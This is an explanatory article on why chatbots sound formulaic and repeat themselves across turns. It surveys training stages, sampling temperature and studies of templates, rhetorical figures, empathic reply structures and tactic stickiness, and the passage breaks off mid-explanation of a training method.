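# Why instruction-tuned chatbots sound formulaic and repeat themselves over several turns

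## How a chatbot is trained and what it sees during a conversation

An instruction-tuned chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out requests. Many users complain about the replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who found that they became "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong" as a chat went on. Complaints like this one mix three separate faults: stock phrases, points repeated after the user has answered them, and a loss of quality late in a conversation.

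An invented conversation shows each fault separately. A user writes that street noise keeps her awake and that she rents her flat and cannot drill into the walls. The chatbot begins, "Great question! Noise isn't just an annoyance, it's a thief of sleep," and recommends heavy curtains. She replies that the noise comes through an air vent on the far side of the room, so curtains wouldn't help. The chatbot answers, "Fair point about the vent. Heavy curtains over the window will still absorb much of the noise." Ten messages later, she has chosen a vent cover and asks for a shopping list. The chatbot includes a drill bit and wall plugs, even though she said she cannot drill into the walls.

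The opening line is stock wording. It contains a template, which is a pattern of grammar, rhetoric or conversational moves that a writer reuses with different content. For example, a writer can use "isn't just X, it's Y" about noise, breakfast or tax law. One such line is little evidence of a habit. To show a habit, a researcher needs many replies to different prompts, and human writing to compare them with.

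The reply about the vent has a different fault. Its wording is plain, and it would have been acceptable advice as a first answer, but the user has just explained why curtains won't work and the reply doesn't address that reason. Only someone who reads the preceding messages can see this. The shopping list would still break a requirement from the user's first message even if it contained no clichés and repeated nothing. A researcher detects that by checking the reply against the task. Each fault can appear without the other two, so there is no reason to assume that they share a cause.

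### Predicting and choosing the next word

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so from its second token onward, a reply depends partly on what the model has already produced.

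Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the probabilities. Always taking the most probable token would give the same output for the same input, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it makes text generic and often repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. The program divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by the temperature before a formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Temperature has the following effect in the four-word example.

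| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Temperature affects the gaps between words' probabilities but not their ranking, which limits how much it can reduce stock phrases. Suppose training has given one opening word a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the more likely word at about 0.91. Much higher settings would lower that further, but with a full vocabulary they would also make nonsensical words more likely. A comparison of how varied two models' outputs are therefore has to use the same temperature for both or report results at several settings.

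### The stages of training

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. It begins with pretraining on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The program always supplies the real text as context, whatever the model predicted, so at this stage the model never has to continue from its own output. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, states that "A base model does not answer you." Given a question, it may well continue with another question, as a page of exam questions would.

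Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into one that answers. The model trains on example conversations, again by predicting the next token, and learns to imitate the replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and had contractors write the model replies. Later collections are larger and often come from other chatbots. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe with about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The model learns habits as well as skills from the examples, so if a large share of them open with a compliment, it learns to do the same.

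The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that people would probably prefer. The chatbot then generated replies to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them with no person reading them at this step. The training program made high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model.

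Human judgments can influence training even less directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model for RLHF and collects no new labels. Other developers replace the human labels with an AI model's judgments, an approach that the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) traces to Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute than RLHF, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model.

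In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and a program checks whether the mathematical answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) trained on two sets of mathematics problems and on prompts with constraints that a program can verify. In the simplest version, the wording of a reply doesn't affect its reward as long as the answer passes. The wording may still change, because training updates weights that also affect style.

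Of these stages, only RLHF and related methods train on preferences by design. Pretraining uses human writing but no judgments of it. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that somebody chose or wrote, but it doesn't compare alternatives. Preferences can still affect supervised fine-tuning indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model partly by the reward model's scores. And a developer who fine-tunes on GPT-4o's replies copies the manner of a model that went through preference training, so a habit that RLHF produced in one chatbot can spread to another.

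The order of the stages varies too. DeepSeek R1, a model known for long written-out reasoning, went through large-scale training on checkable answers, then another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning that combined checkable answers with preference reward models. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and merge their skills into one final model; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3. Commercial developers publish less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies among the considerations behind its rewards, and says that an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. In its model report of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes "substantial post-training" of its newest Claude models without listing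 the stages. An outsider who finds a stock phrase in one of these products can't tell from the product alone where it came from. To trace it, researchers need open models whose developers have released a copy from each stage.

### What the model reads before each reply

A chatbot's weights do not change during a conversation. A prompt changes only the model's input and the calculations that follow from it. Providers do update their chatbots, but centrally and every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The same weights therefore produce a chatbot's first reply and its twentieth. If the twentieth is worse, then apart from randomness in sampling, the difference must come from the text the model received.

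The model's input normally includes all earlier messages from both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that the interface keeps no record by default, so the programmer's software sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same basic arrangement. Both companies can also store the history and attach it automatically, but the model still needs the earlier messages as input, and OpenAI charges for them each time.

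When the user objects in the invented conversation, the model's input consists of any standing instructions from the developer, her first message, the chatbot's recommendation of heavy curtains, and the objection. The model predicts its next words from all of this text, including its own recommendation. Having the recommendation there may help, since the user is talking about it, but it may also make the new reply resemble the old one. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, assumptions or matters of style that carry over from a model's earlier replies in this way. According to Anthropic's guide, messages labeled as Claude's need not have come from Claude. Researchers can therefore test the effect by deleting, shortening or replacing an earlier reply, and the model will continue from the altered record.

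A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, including both input and output. For GPT-4o, now an old model, it is 128,000 tokens. When a conversation approaches the limit, some products summarize the early messages, and a summary may omit a requirement. If a chatbot ignores the ban on drilling in a very long chat, the ban may have dropped out of the input. After only a dozen short messages, it is almost certainly still there, and the model has failed to use it.

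### Rating one reply or a whole conversation

Standard RLHF treats each reply as a separate episode. Ouyang and colleagues' training program presented a prompt, took one reply, computed a reward and ended the episode. Lambert notes that in RLHF generally, the reply does not determine the next prompt. The prompt may include earlier messages, so the reward can take them into account, but it can't depend on what the user would have written next.

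The alternative is to let raters compare two entire conversations that began in the same way. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, using the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who sees only that moment has trouble choosing, because the value of asking depends on how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. A rater who sees both complete conversations can tell which one got the user what she needed.

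The two schemes catch different problems in the street noise conversation. A rater who sees only the second recommendation of curtains will find it sensible, while one who also sees the history can mark it down for ignoring the vent. The drill bit on the shopping list, though, may result from a mistake several replies earlier, and only a rating of the whole conversation can penalize that mistake for it. Such a rating is a vaguer signal, because it covers a dozen replies and the training method has to determine which of them were responsible. Neither scheme compares separate conversations, so if a chatbot greets a million users with the same compliment, the repetition goes unnoticed because each rater sees it only once.

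### What different kinds of evidence can show

The simplest way to study stock wording is to compare texts. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compares human and model replies to people in distress by labeling the moves in each reply, such as sharing a personal experience. This kind of comparison can show that models write more uniformly than people, but not which training stage causes this, because a finished chatbot has been through all of them.

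Logs of real conversations also show the order of events. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) labels the moves in successive replies and calculates how often a move returns in the next one. But users in logs react to the chatbot and steer it, so a chatbot that gives advice five times in a row may have been asked for it each time.

Theorists start with a training objective and derive which behavior would earn the highest reward. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, and a proof doesn't show whether an actual training run came near the optimum.

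In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition and keep the rest the same. Huang and colleagues took logged conversations and had models answer the same message with the full history and with reduced versions of it, such as one with each earlier reply cut to a single sentence. Over enough cases, the randomness of sampling averages out, and any remaining difference between the answers comes from the edit. Researchers can also compare copies of a model from before and after a training stage, but a stage usually introduces new data and a new objective together, so the comparison alone can't separate their effects.

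Retraining a model tests whether a proposed remedy works. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with an added reward for moves that differ from those in the previous reply. Success in such a test shows that the added reward can change the habit, but not where the habit came from. A new reward could suppress the habit even if it came from another source, such as the examples in supervised fine-tuning.

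## Chatbot replies compared with human writing

Readers who call a text formulaic may be reacting to its phrases, its grammar or the order in which it makes its points. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), which sorts readers' objections to AI writing into categories, uses the word "templatedness" for an over-reliance on formulaic structures of any kind. One of its examples is "Dr. Williams, an expert at Yale University, confirmed that", which becomes a problem only when every quotation in an article starts the same way.

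The measures below apply to single replies or to a model's replies to many separate prompts, so they can't detect repetition within a conversation. Researchers measure that with tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one reply appears again in the next.

### Repeated words and phrases

The simplest method is to count words and short word sequences. Raw counts are of little use because both models and people write "of the" more often than "tapestry of". *Antislop* (2025) therefore ranks words and two- and three-word sequences by how much more often models use them than people do in creative writing. Its human rates come from a general word-frequency library, Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. The lists for different models overlap strongly.

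*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines the four-word sequences with which models open their stories. The most common opener accounted for 2.7% to 4.4% of openings at the median model and 22% at the most repetitive one. People who reviewed the 80 most frequent candidates in English and Spanish judged 94% to be clichés. The rest were genre conventions, such as "once upon a time", which can't be distinguished from clichés by frequency alone.

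Chatbots use some of the phrases that readers associate with them no more often than people do. *SlopBench* (2026) compares model and human rates for sixteen classes of supposed giveaways, including "delve", em dashes and apologies, in emails, essays, chat and social media posts. A class scores 0 if models use it no more than people do and 100 if they use it at least three times as often. For the median model, six classes, including three of the best-known, scored 0 in every kind of text where they were scored. "Elevate" and similar product language scored 100 in essays and 0 in the other three kinds of text, so a list of banned words compiled from essays would be of little use for emails.

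### Grammatical templates

Counting repeated phrases misses patterns in which the words change but the grammatical structure stays the same. To find these, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced every word with its part of speech and searched for repeated sequences of those labels.

| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun | preposition | noun |
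|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | The | director | offers | a | tender | portrait | of | grief |
| News summary | The | report | provides | a | sober | account | of | inflation |

The sentences have the same grammar from beginning to end, but the only words they share are "the", "a" and "of", and they have no two-word sequence in common. Shaib and colleagues define a template as a sequence of labels that occurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts, so two matching sentences aren't enough to make one. They looked at sequences of four to eight labels and kept the hundred most frequent. In 500 movie summaries by OLMo-7B, a small open model, they counted 103 cases of a verb followed by an article, two adjectives joined by "and", and a noun, such as "creates a unique and intense viewing experience".

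Shaib and colleagues used three measures. The compression ratio is the size of the labeled text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. These programs store a repeated string once and point back to it, so more repetition gives a higher ratio. When OLMo-7B started from an empty prompt and always took its most probable token, it produced the same text every time, so the ratio was 702.8. With ordinary random sampling, it was 5.81. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. The third measure is the average number of templates divided by the average text length in words, which adjusts for the fact that a longer text has more chances to contain a template.

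The choice between the last two measures greatly affects the comparison with human writing. The following figures are for templates of six labels, and the human texts are the reference summaries that came with each dataset.

| Writer | Movie summaries: with a template | Per 100 words | Medical reviews: with a template | Per 100 words | News summaries: with a template | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
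| People | 46.4% | 4.0 | 83.3% | 4.9 | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 4.1 | 74.0% | 3.0 | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 4.3 | 99.5% | 4.3 | 89.9% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 15.1 | 99.5% | 3.0 | 83.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 4.1 | 95.7% | 1.1 | 91.0% | 2.6 |

In movie summaries, the models that Shaib and colleagues tested have about twice the template rate of people. Much of that gap comes from text length, since GPT-4o and OLMo-7B use barely more templates per word than people do. In news summaries, the models still use about twice as many templates per word as people. In medical reviews, where human authors follow a strict format, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but any later count that ignores length will have the same problem.

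More random sampling hardly helped. About 97% of OLMo-7B's movie summaries contained a template at every temperature tested. A template can stay the same when the words change, so a higher temperature may bring in less probable adjectives without changing the grammar around them.

### Templates in the pretraining data

Shaib and colleagues could look for the origin of the templates because OLMo's developers published its training data and copies of the model from different points in training. They took a 10-billion-token sample of the pretraining text, listed its 50,000 most common six-label sequences and checked how many of the model's templates were on the list. Their abstract reports that 76% of templates in model text appear in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text.

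The body of the paper gives 75% and 34%, and describes the lower figure differently, as the share for random sequences that are not templates. If that description is right, some of the gap follows from the method. Templates are frequent sequences by definition, so a list of common sequences will contain more templates than random sequences, whoever wrote the text. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than the abstract suggests.

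Shaib and colleagues' result on timing doesn't have this problem. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. In the first saved copy of OLMo, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, perplexity had fallen to about 200 for the templates and about 500 for other sequences. The model therefore already favored the templates before any training on human preferences.

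Patterns that the model learned in pretraining can't have come from RLHF, which counts against blaming RLHF alone. The comparison of finished models also counts against this. Mistral-7B and the two Alpaca models were instruction-tuned but, unlike OLMo and the Llama models, weren't trained further on human preferences. Between 89% and nearly 100% of their movie summaries still contained a template. However, the example replies used to tune them might have passed on habits from a preference-trained chatbot.

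RLHF may still make chatbots use templates more often. Pretraining text comes mostly from people, so a template that is common there is also common in human writing. That does not explain why a chatbot uses it more often than people do.

### The "not X but Y" figure

A rhetorical figure is more specific than a grammatical template because it also has a purpose. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines epanorthosis, the figure that readers of chatbot text complain about most readily. The classical term means going back over a statement to strengthen, soften or retract it. In the emphatic version, the writer rejects a modest description in favor of a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

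Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short English texts in several genres and counted how often the figure occurred per 10,000 words. The prompts didn't mention it.

| Genre | People | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
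| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers. The differences in the other genres could easily be due to chance. Even the two clearer results are only suggestive, since neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when orators may have used the figure more freely than speakers do now.

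The counting program is a bigger worry. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. He did not check the English version this way. If it has the same error rates, the human figures are much too high, and the models' overuse in speeches is larger than the table suggests. Their underuse in informal answers would almost disappear, since the corrected figures would be roughly 1.4 for humans and 1.1 for models, rather than 8.2 and 1.3.

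Boggia also tried to reduce the figure in Italian texts, where Claude used it two to five times as often as the human writers in his small samples. The rates below are per 10,000 words.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
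| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on plain replies | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 60.3 | 68.9 |

When instructed to write affirmatively and avoid the construction, models used it less in speeches and essays. They also used it less in promotional texts, but that drop could be due to chance. The two larger Claude models stopped using it altogether, so they could evidently make the same kind of point in other ways and had been using this construction by default.

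Direct preference optimization was the only method that failed. The model learned to rank the plain version of each training pair above the emphatic one but kept writing the emphatic kind. Boggia used 570 pairs in this attempt and 797 examples in the successful one, so the results don't show that imitation works better than preferences in general. He also recognized that the rate shouldn't be zero, since people use the rhetorical figure too. Applying the fine-tuning at three-quarters strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3, close to the human rate of about 12. He checked only informally whether the texts kept their meaning.

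Boggia suspects that RLHF is the main cause, reasoning that raters like confident phrasing. His experiments can't confirm this because they don't compare a base model with its tuned version. He does cite other work in which tuned models differed from people in style more than base models did.

### The order of moves in supportive replies

Replies can follow the same steps even when they avoid stock phrases and repeated grammar. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* breaks replies to people in distress into ten tactics: expressing emotion, encouraging, validating feelings, giving information, paraphrasing, suggesting another way to see the situation, sharing a personal experience, advising, offering help and asking questions. It compares 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all replying to Reddit posts.

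The researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, with one letter for each tactic, in order, and searched for a pattern that fitted as many strings as possible. The template they found may open with an expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrase and validation follow, in either order and any number of times, and encouragement may come next. The rest alternates between two kinds of passage. One contains advice, information and paraphrase, and the other contains validation, encouragement, emotion or a new way to see the situation. A reply that stops partway through this sequence also counts as a match.

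| Replies | Match the template | Share of a matching reply that the template covers |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first study | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Paid human writers, first study | 40% | 82% |
| Models, second study | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Reddit commenters, second study | 6% | 90% |

The second study is the better test because the researchers built the template from replies in the first study, then applied it unchanged to replies from newer models. The template is loose and allows a lot of reordering, but the human replies show that it doesn't fit just any text.

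The two groups of people differ almost as strikingly as people and models do. The paid writers had a background in psychology, and the Reddit commenters were volunteers whose replies other users had rated highly. Commenters shared a personal experience in 68% of replies and paid writers in 17%, while the models in the first study never did. The template has no place for such an experience, so someone who mentions her own divorce will usually depart from it. Some of the models' uniformity therefore comes from not sharing personal experiences, which a chatbot can't honestly do.

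In the first study, the models' replies contained between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics on average, and people's contained 5.5. But the models chose nearly the same tactics each time. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, paraphrased in every reply and gave advice in 96% of them.

Independent raters gave the models' replies in the first study average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. The researchers suggest that the template is the reason. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by having people rate replies with the same content in a different order. The raters also judged individual replies, and someone who gets the same sequence every evening for a month may feel differently about it.

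### Similarity within and between models

Two replies can also express the same idea in different words and a different order. To detect this, researchers convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind that users send to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some overlaps were word for word. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help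 page.

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Random pairs of replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues note that they are not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison: pairs of the original replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent agreement comes from sharing a topic, a language and a rough length.

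The shared request explains only part of the similarity between the models' replies. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored that high, depending on how they identified the ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human preference. Neither paper has human answers to the same request that could show whether they are.

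*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares a group of models with a group of people on the same creative prompts. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even after the researchers allowed for similarities between related models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. The prompts came from creativity tests, so the gap may be larger or smaller for everyday requests.

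### Whether readers notice only because they read so much

Someone who reads chatbot text all day will often come across "not X but Y" and may start to see it everywhere. Chatbots might be no more formulaic than people, and heavy users might overestimate habits they have learned to look for. The low scores for some well-known giveaways in *SlopBench* are consistent with this.

Computer counts are one way to test this suspicion, since they don't depend on whether a reader is tired of a phrase. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tests it more directly, with human readers. The researchers had a model write a counterpart to each of a set of published articles, with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, then asked readers which texts came from a model. If exposure only made people suspicious, heavy users would also mistake many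 human-written articles for a model's.

Five people who often used chatbots for writing correctly identified 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones as AI-written. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 56.7% of the model's articles and 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. These four tended to treat rare words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, while the frequent users looked for particular words and formulaic structures. Across 300 articles, half by people and half by three different models, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once.

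Five readers are a small sample, and their accuracy varied. One caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the texts really differ. The objection is right that exposure matters, because it made the frequent users accurate, and people without it mostly failed to see the difference.

Every writer has habits, but a chatbot's may be easier to notice because a user may read more by one chatbot in a month than by any single author in a lifetime. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), twelve *New York Times* writers differed more from one another in grammar than they did from the models, and the models differed very little among themselves. A chatbot's grammar may therefore be close to the human average, and its sameness may become obvious only because users are reading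 that average instead of many individual writers.

Newer models do have distinct styles when researchers look at more than grammar. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six recent models formed six separate clusters. Reviews by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were farther from the human reviews than the other two models' were, and also less varied. None of the comparisons above uses hundreds of replies by one model and hundreds by one person, which would be needed to tell whether a chatbot is more repetitive than a single prolific writer.

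### What a fair human baseline needs

At a minimum, people and models should answer the same prompts in the same genre, at about the same length. The medical reviews and the speeches above show how much the human rate can vary by genre. Researchers also need to decide whom the model should resemble. Paid writers and Reddit commenters gave such different answers to people in distress that either group alone would have misrepresented human writing.

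Human writing also varies from one passage to the next, and a measure has to allow for that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how much consecutive passages of human writing differ and expresses the gap between model and human in units of that variation. A model's text therefore looks unusual only if it differs from a human passage more than the next human passage would.

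*The Economist* had four chatbots write versions of its articles and compared them with the originals over 1.2 million words. According to its description, quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026) on his blog, it also compared the chatbots' texts with journalism from CNN and two American newspapers, to avoid mistaking its own house style for a general difference between human and chatbot writing. The prompts were AI-generated summaries of the articles, which may have passed on some chatbot phrasing.

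Text that is certainly human-written has become hard to find. Pew Research Center ran 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 through an AI detector and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10%. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three prompts, they discarded most of the submissions because they suspected chatbots had written them. Older text avoids this problem, but it means comparing the models' modern prose with writing from another era, such as the Lincoln speeches in Boggia's study. Even new writing verified as human may be influenced by chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that words such as "delve" and "intricate" are becoming more common in English. If people are picking them up from chatbots, chatbots will look less distinctive against current human writing than they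 did before people began adopting these words.

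## Repetition from one turn to the next in recorded conversations

Researchers need records of whole conversations to measure how often chatbots repeat themselves. The most detailed measurements come from conversations in which users wanted emotional support.

### Measuring repeated tactics

Zhan and colleagues collected 322 such conversations, containing 1,719 chatbot replies. Some came from WildChat, a collection of chats that users let researchers record in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. The rest came from *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset of extended conversations in which users rated the chatbot's empathy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B generated the replies.

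For comparison, Zhan and colleagues used 50 conversations with 315 replies by people. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), these people were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and spent four minutes at a time supporting a partner who described a problem at work.

The researchers looked for the same ten tactics that the earlier study had used to find a template in single supportive replies. To tell whether a sentence contained a given tactic, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,164 sentences that a trained annotator had labeled. On human-written sentences outside its training data, the model had an average F1 score of 0.80. F1 is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The model was best at recognizing questions (0.94) and worst at recognizing attempts to change how someone sees a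 situation (0.59).

With every reply labeled, tactic stickiness is easy to calculate. Suppose a chatbot replies six times to a user who is unhappy at work.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains advice | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Advice appears in replies 1, 2, 3 and 5. It recurs in the very next reply after replies 1 and 2 but not after 3 and 5, so its stickiness is two out of four, or 0.5. Different advice still counts as a recurrence, such as a suggestion to talk to the manager followed by one to take a walk.

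Zhan and colleagues compared stickiness with more familiar measures of similarity between consecutive replies.

| Writer | Pairs of replies | Overlap in two-word sequences | BERTScore | Tactic stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

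The models' stickiness was about twice that of people, but the two groups had almost the same BERTScores. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word closest to it in meaning, in context, in the other text. It then averages the similarities. Two replies with different meanings can still do the same thing, as "Talk to your manager" and "Try a short walk at lunch" both give advice. "Your manager ignored you" is close in meaning to "Did your manager ignore you?", although the first is a paraphrase and the second a question. Consecutive replies also tend to share a topic, which raises the score for both models and people.

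The repetition shows up in simple word counts but not in BERTScore, so the paper's abstract is only partly right to call it "invisible to standard similarity metrics". The models' overlap in two-word sequences was four to five times as high as people's. Some of that difference may be due to length, as with grammatical templates.

### How much repetition to expect by chance

A tactic that appears in most replies will often appear twice in a row even if each reply is independent of the last. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies and information in 63% to 80%. If a chatbot gives advice in 80% of its replies, independently each time, the stickiness of advice is 0.8. In the six-reply example, advice appears in four of the six replies, so independent choices would give a stickiness of about 0.67. The actual stickiness is lower, at 0.5, so it doesn't suggest that giving advice in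 one reply makes the chatbot more likely to give it in the next.

Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a tactic appeared after a reply that did not contain it. If replies were independent, this rate would equal the stickiness. The two rates were fairly close for people, but the models were much more likely to use a tactic when the previous reply had contained it, a gap that heavy use of advice can't produce by itself.

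Differences between users, however, could produce this repetition even if the chatbot isn't stuck. Suppose half of users want practical help and get advice in 90% of replies, while the other half want to talk and get it in 10%. The chatbot is giving each user what they want, and within each conversation, whether a reply contains advice doesn't depend on the reply before it. But when a researcher pools the conversations, advice follows advice 82% of the time and follows a reply without advice only 18% of the time.

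The human conversations left less room for such differences because they were all about work. They also came from Lend an Ear, a platform where a language model plays the distressed person using a prepared background story, according to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). Zhan and colleagues print three of the conversations, and two of them open with the same sentence.

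The human replies were also short, averaging 21 words and about two tactics each, so they had fewer chances to repeat a tactic than replies with five. The comparison between 0.27 and 0.50 or more therefore does not separate the difference between people and chatbots from differences in topic, time limit and length. The three models date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current ones. A fairer test would have people and current models reply to the same users at a similar length.

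### Whether the repetition bothers users

In 69 of the SENSE-7 conversations, users rated their experience afterward. Those whose chatbot had higher tactic stickiness tended to be less willing to use it again, with a rank correlation of -0.287, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rankings. The correlations with three other ratings (success, engagement and a positive interaction) were also negative but weaker, between -0.155 and -0.177, and could easily be due to chance.

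Zhan and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "direct evidence" that tactic repetition has consequences. They ran eight tests, four for stickiness and four for the number of new tactics, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Something other than repetition could also explain the result. Someone whose problem isn't solved by any suggestion may receive many suggestions and leave unhappy because the problem is still there.

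Interviews provide more direct evidence, though from fewer people. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a chatbot that coached users over several weeks to be more physically active. Users mostly found it fluent and easy to use, but complained that later sessions were short and repetitive and offered little new advice on how to walk more. Many did not notice when the researchers switched between more and less empathetic versions.

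### Training a model to vary its tactics

Zhan and colleagues' training method, MINT, adds a reward for changing tactics. They used it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which have 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. For each conversation history, the model wrote eight replies. A reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counseling replies scored each reply's quality, and a formula scored its novelty. Training then made the replies with the best combined scores more probable, with a penalty for replies longer than 200 tokens.

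The novelty score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

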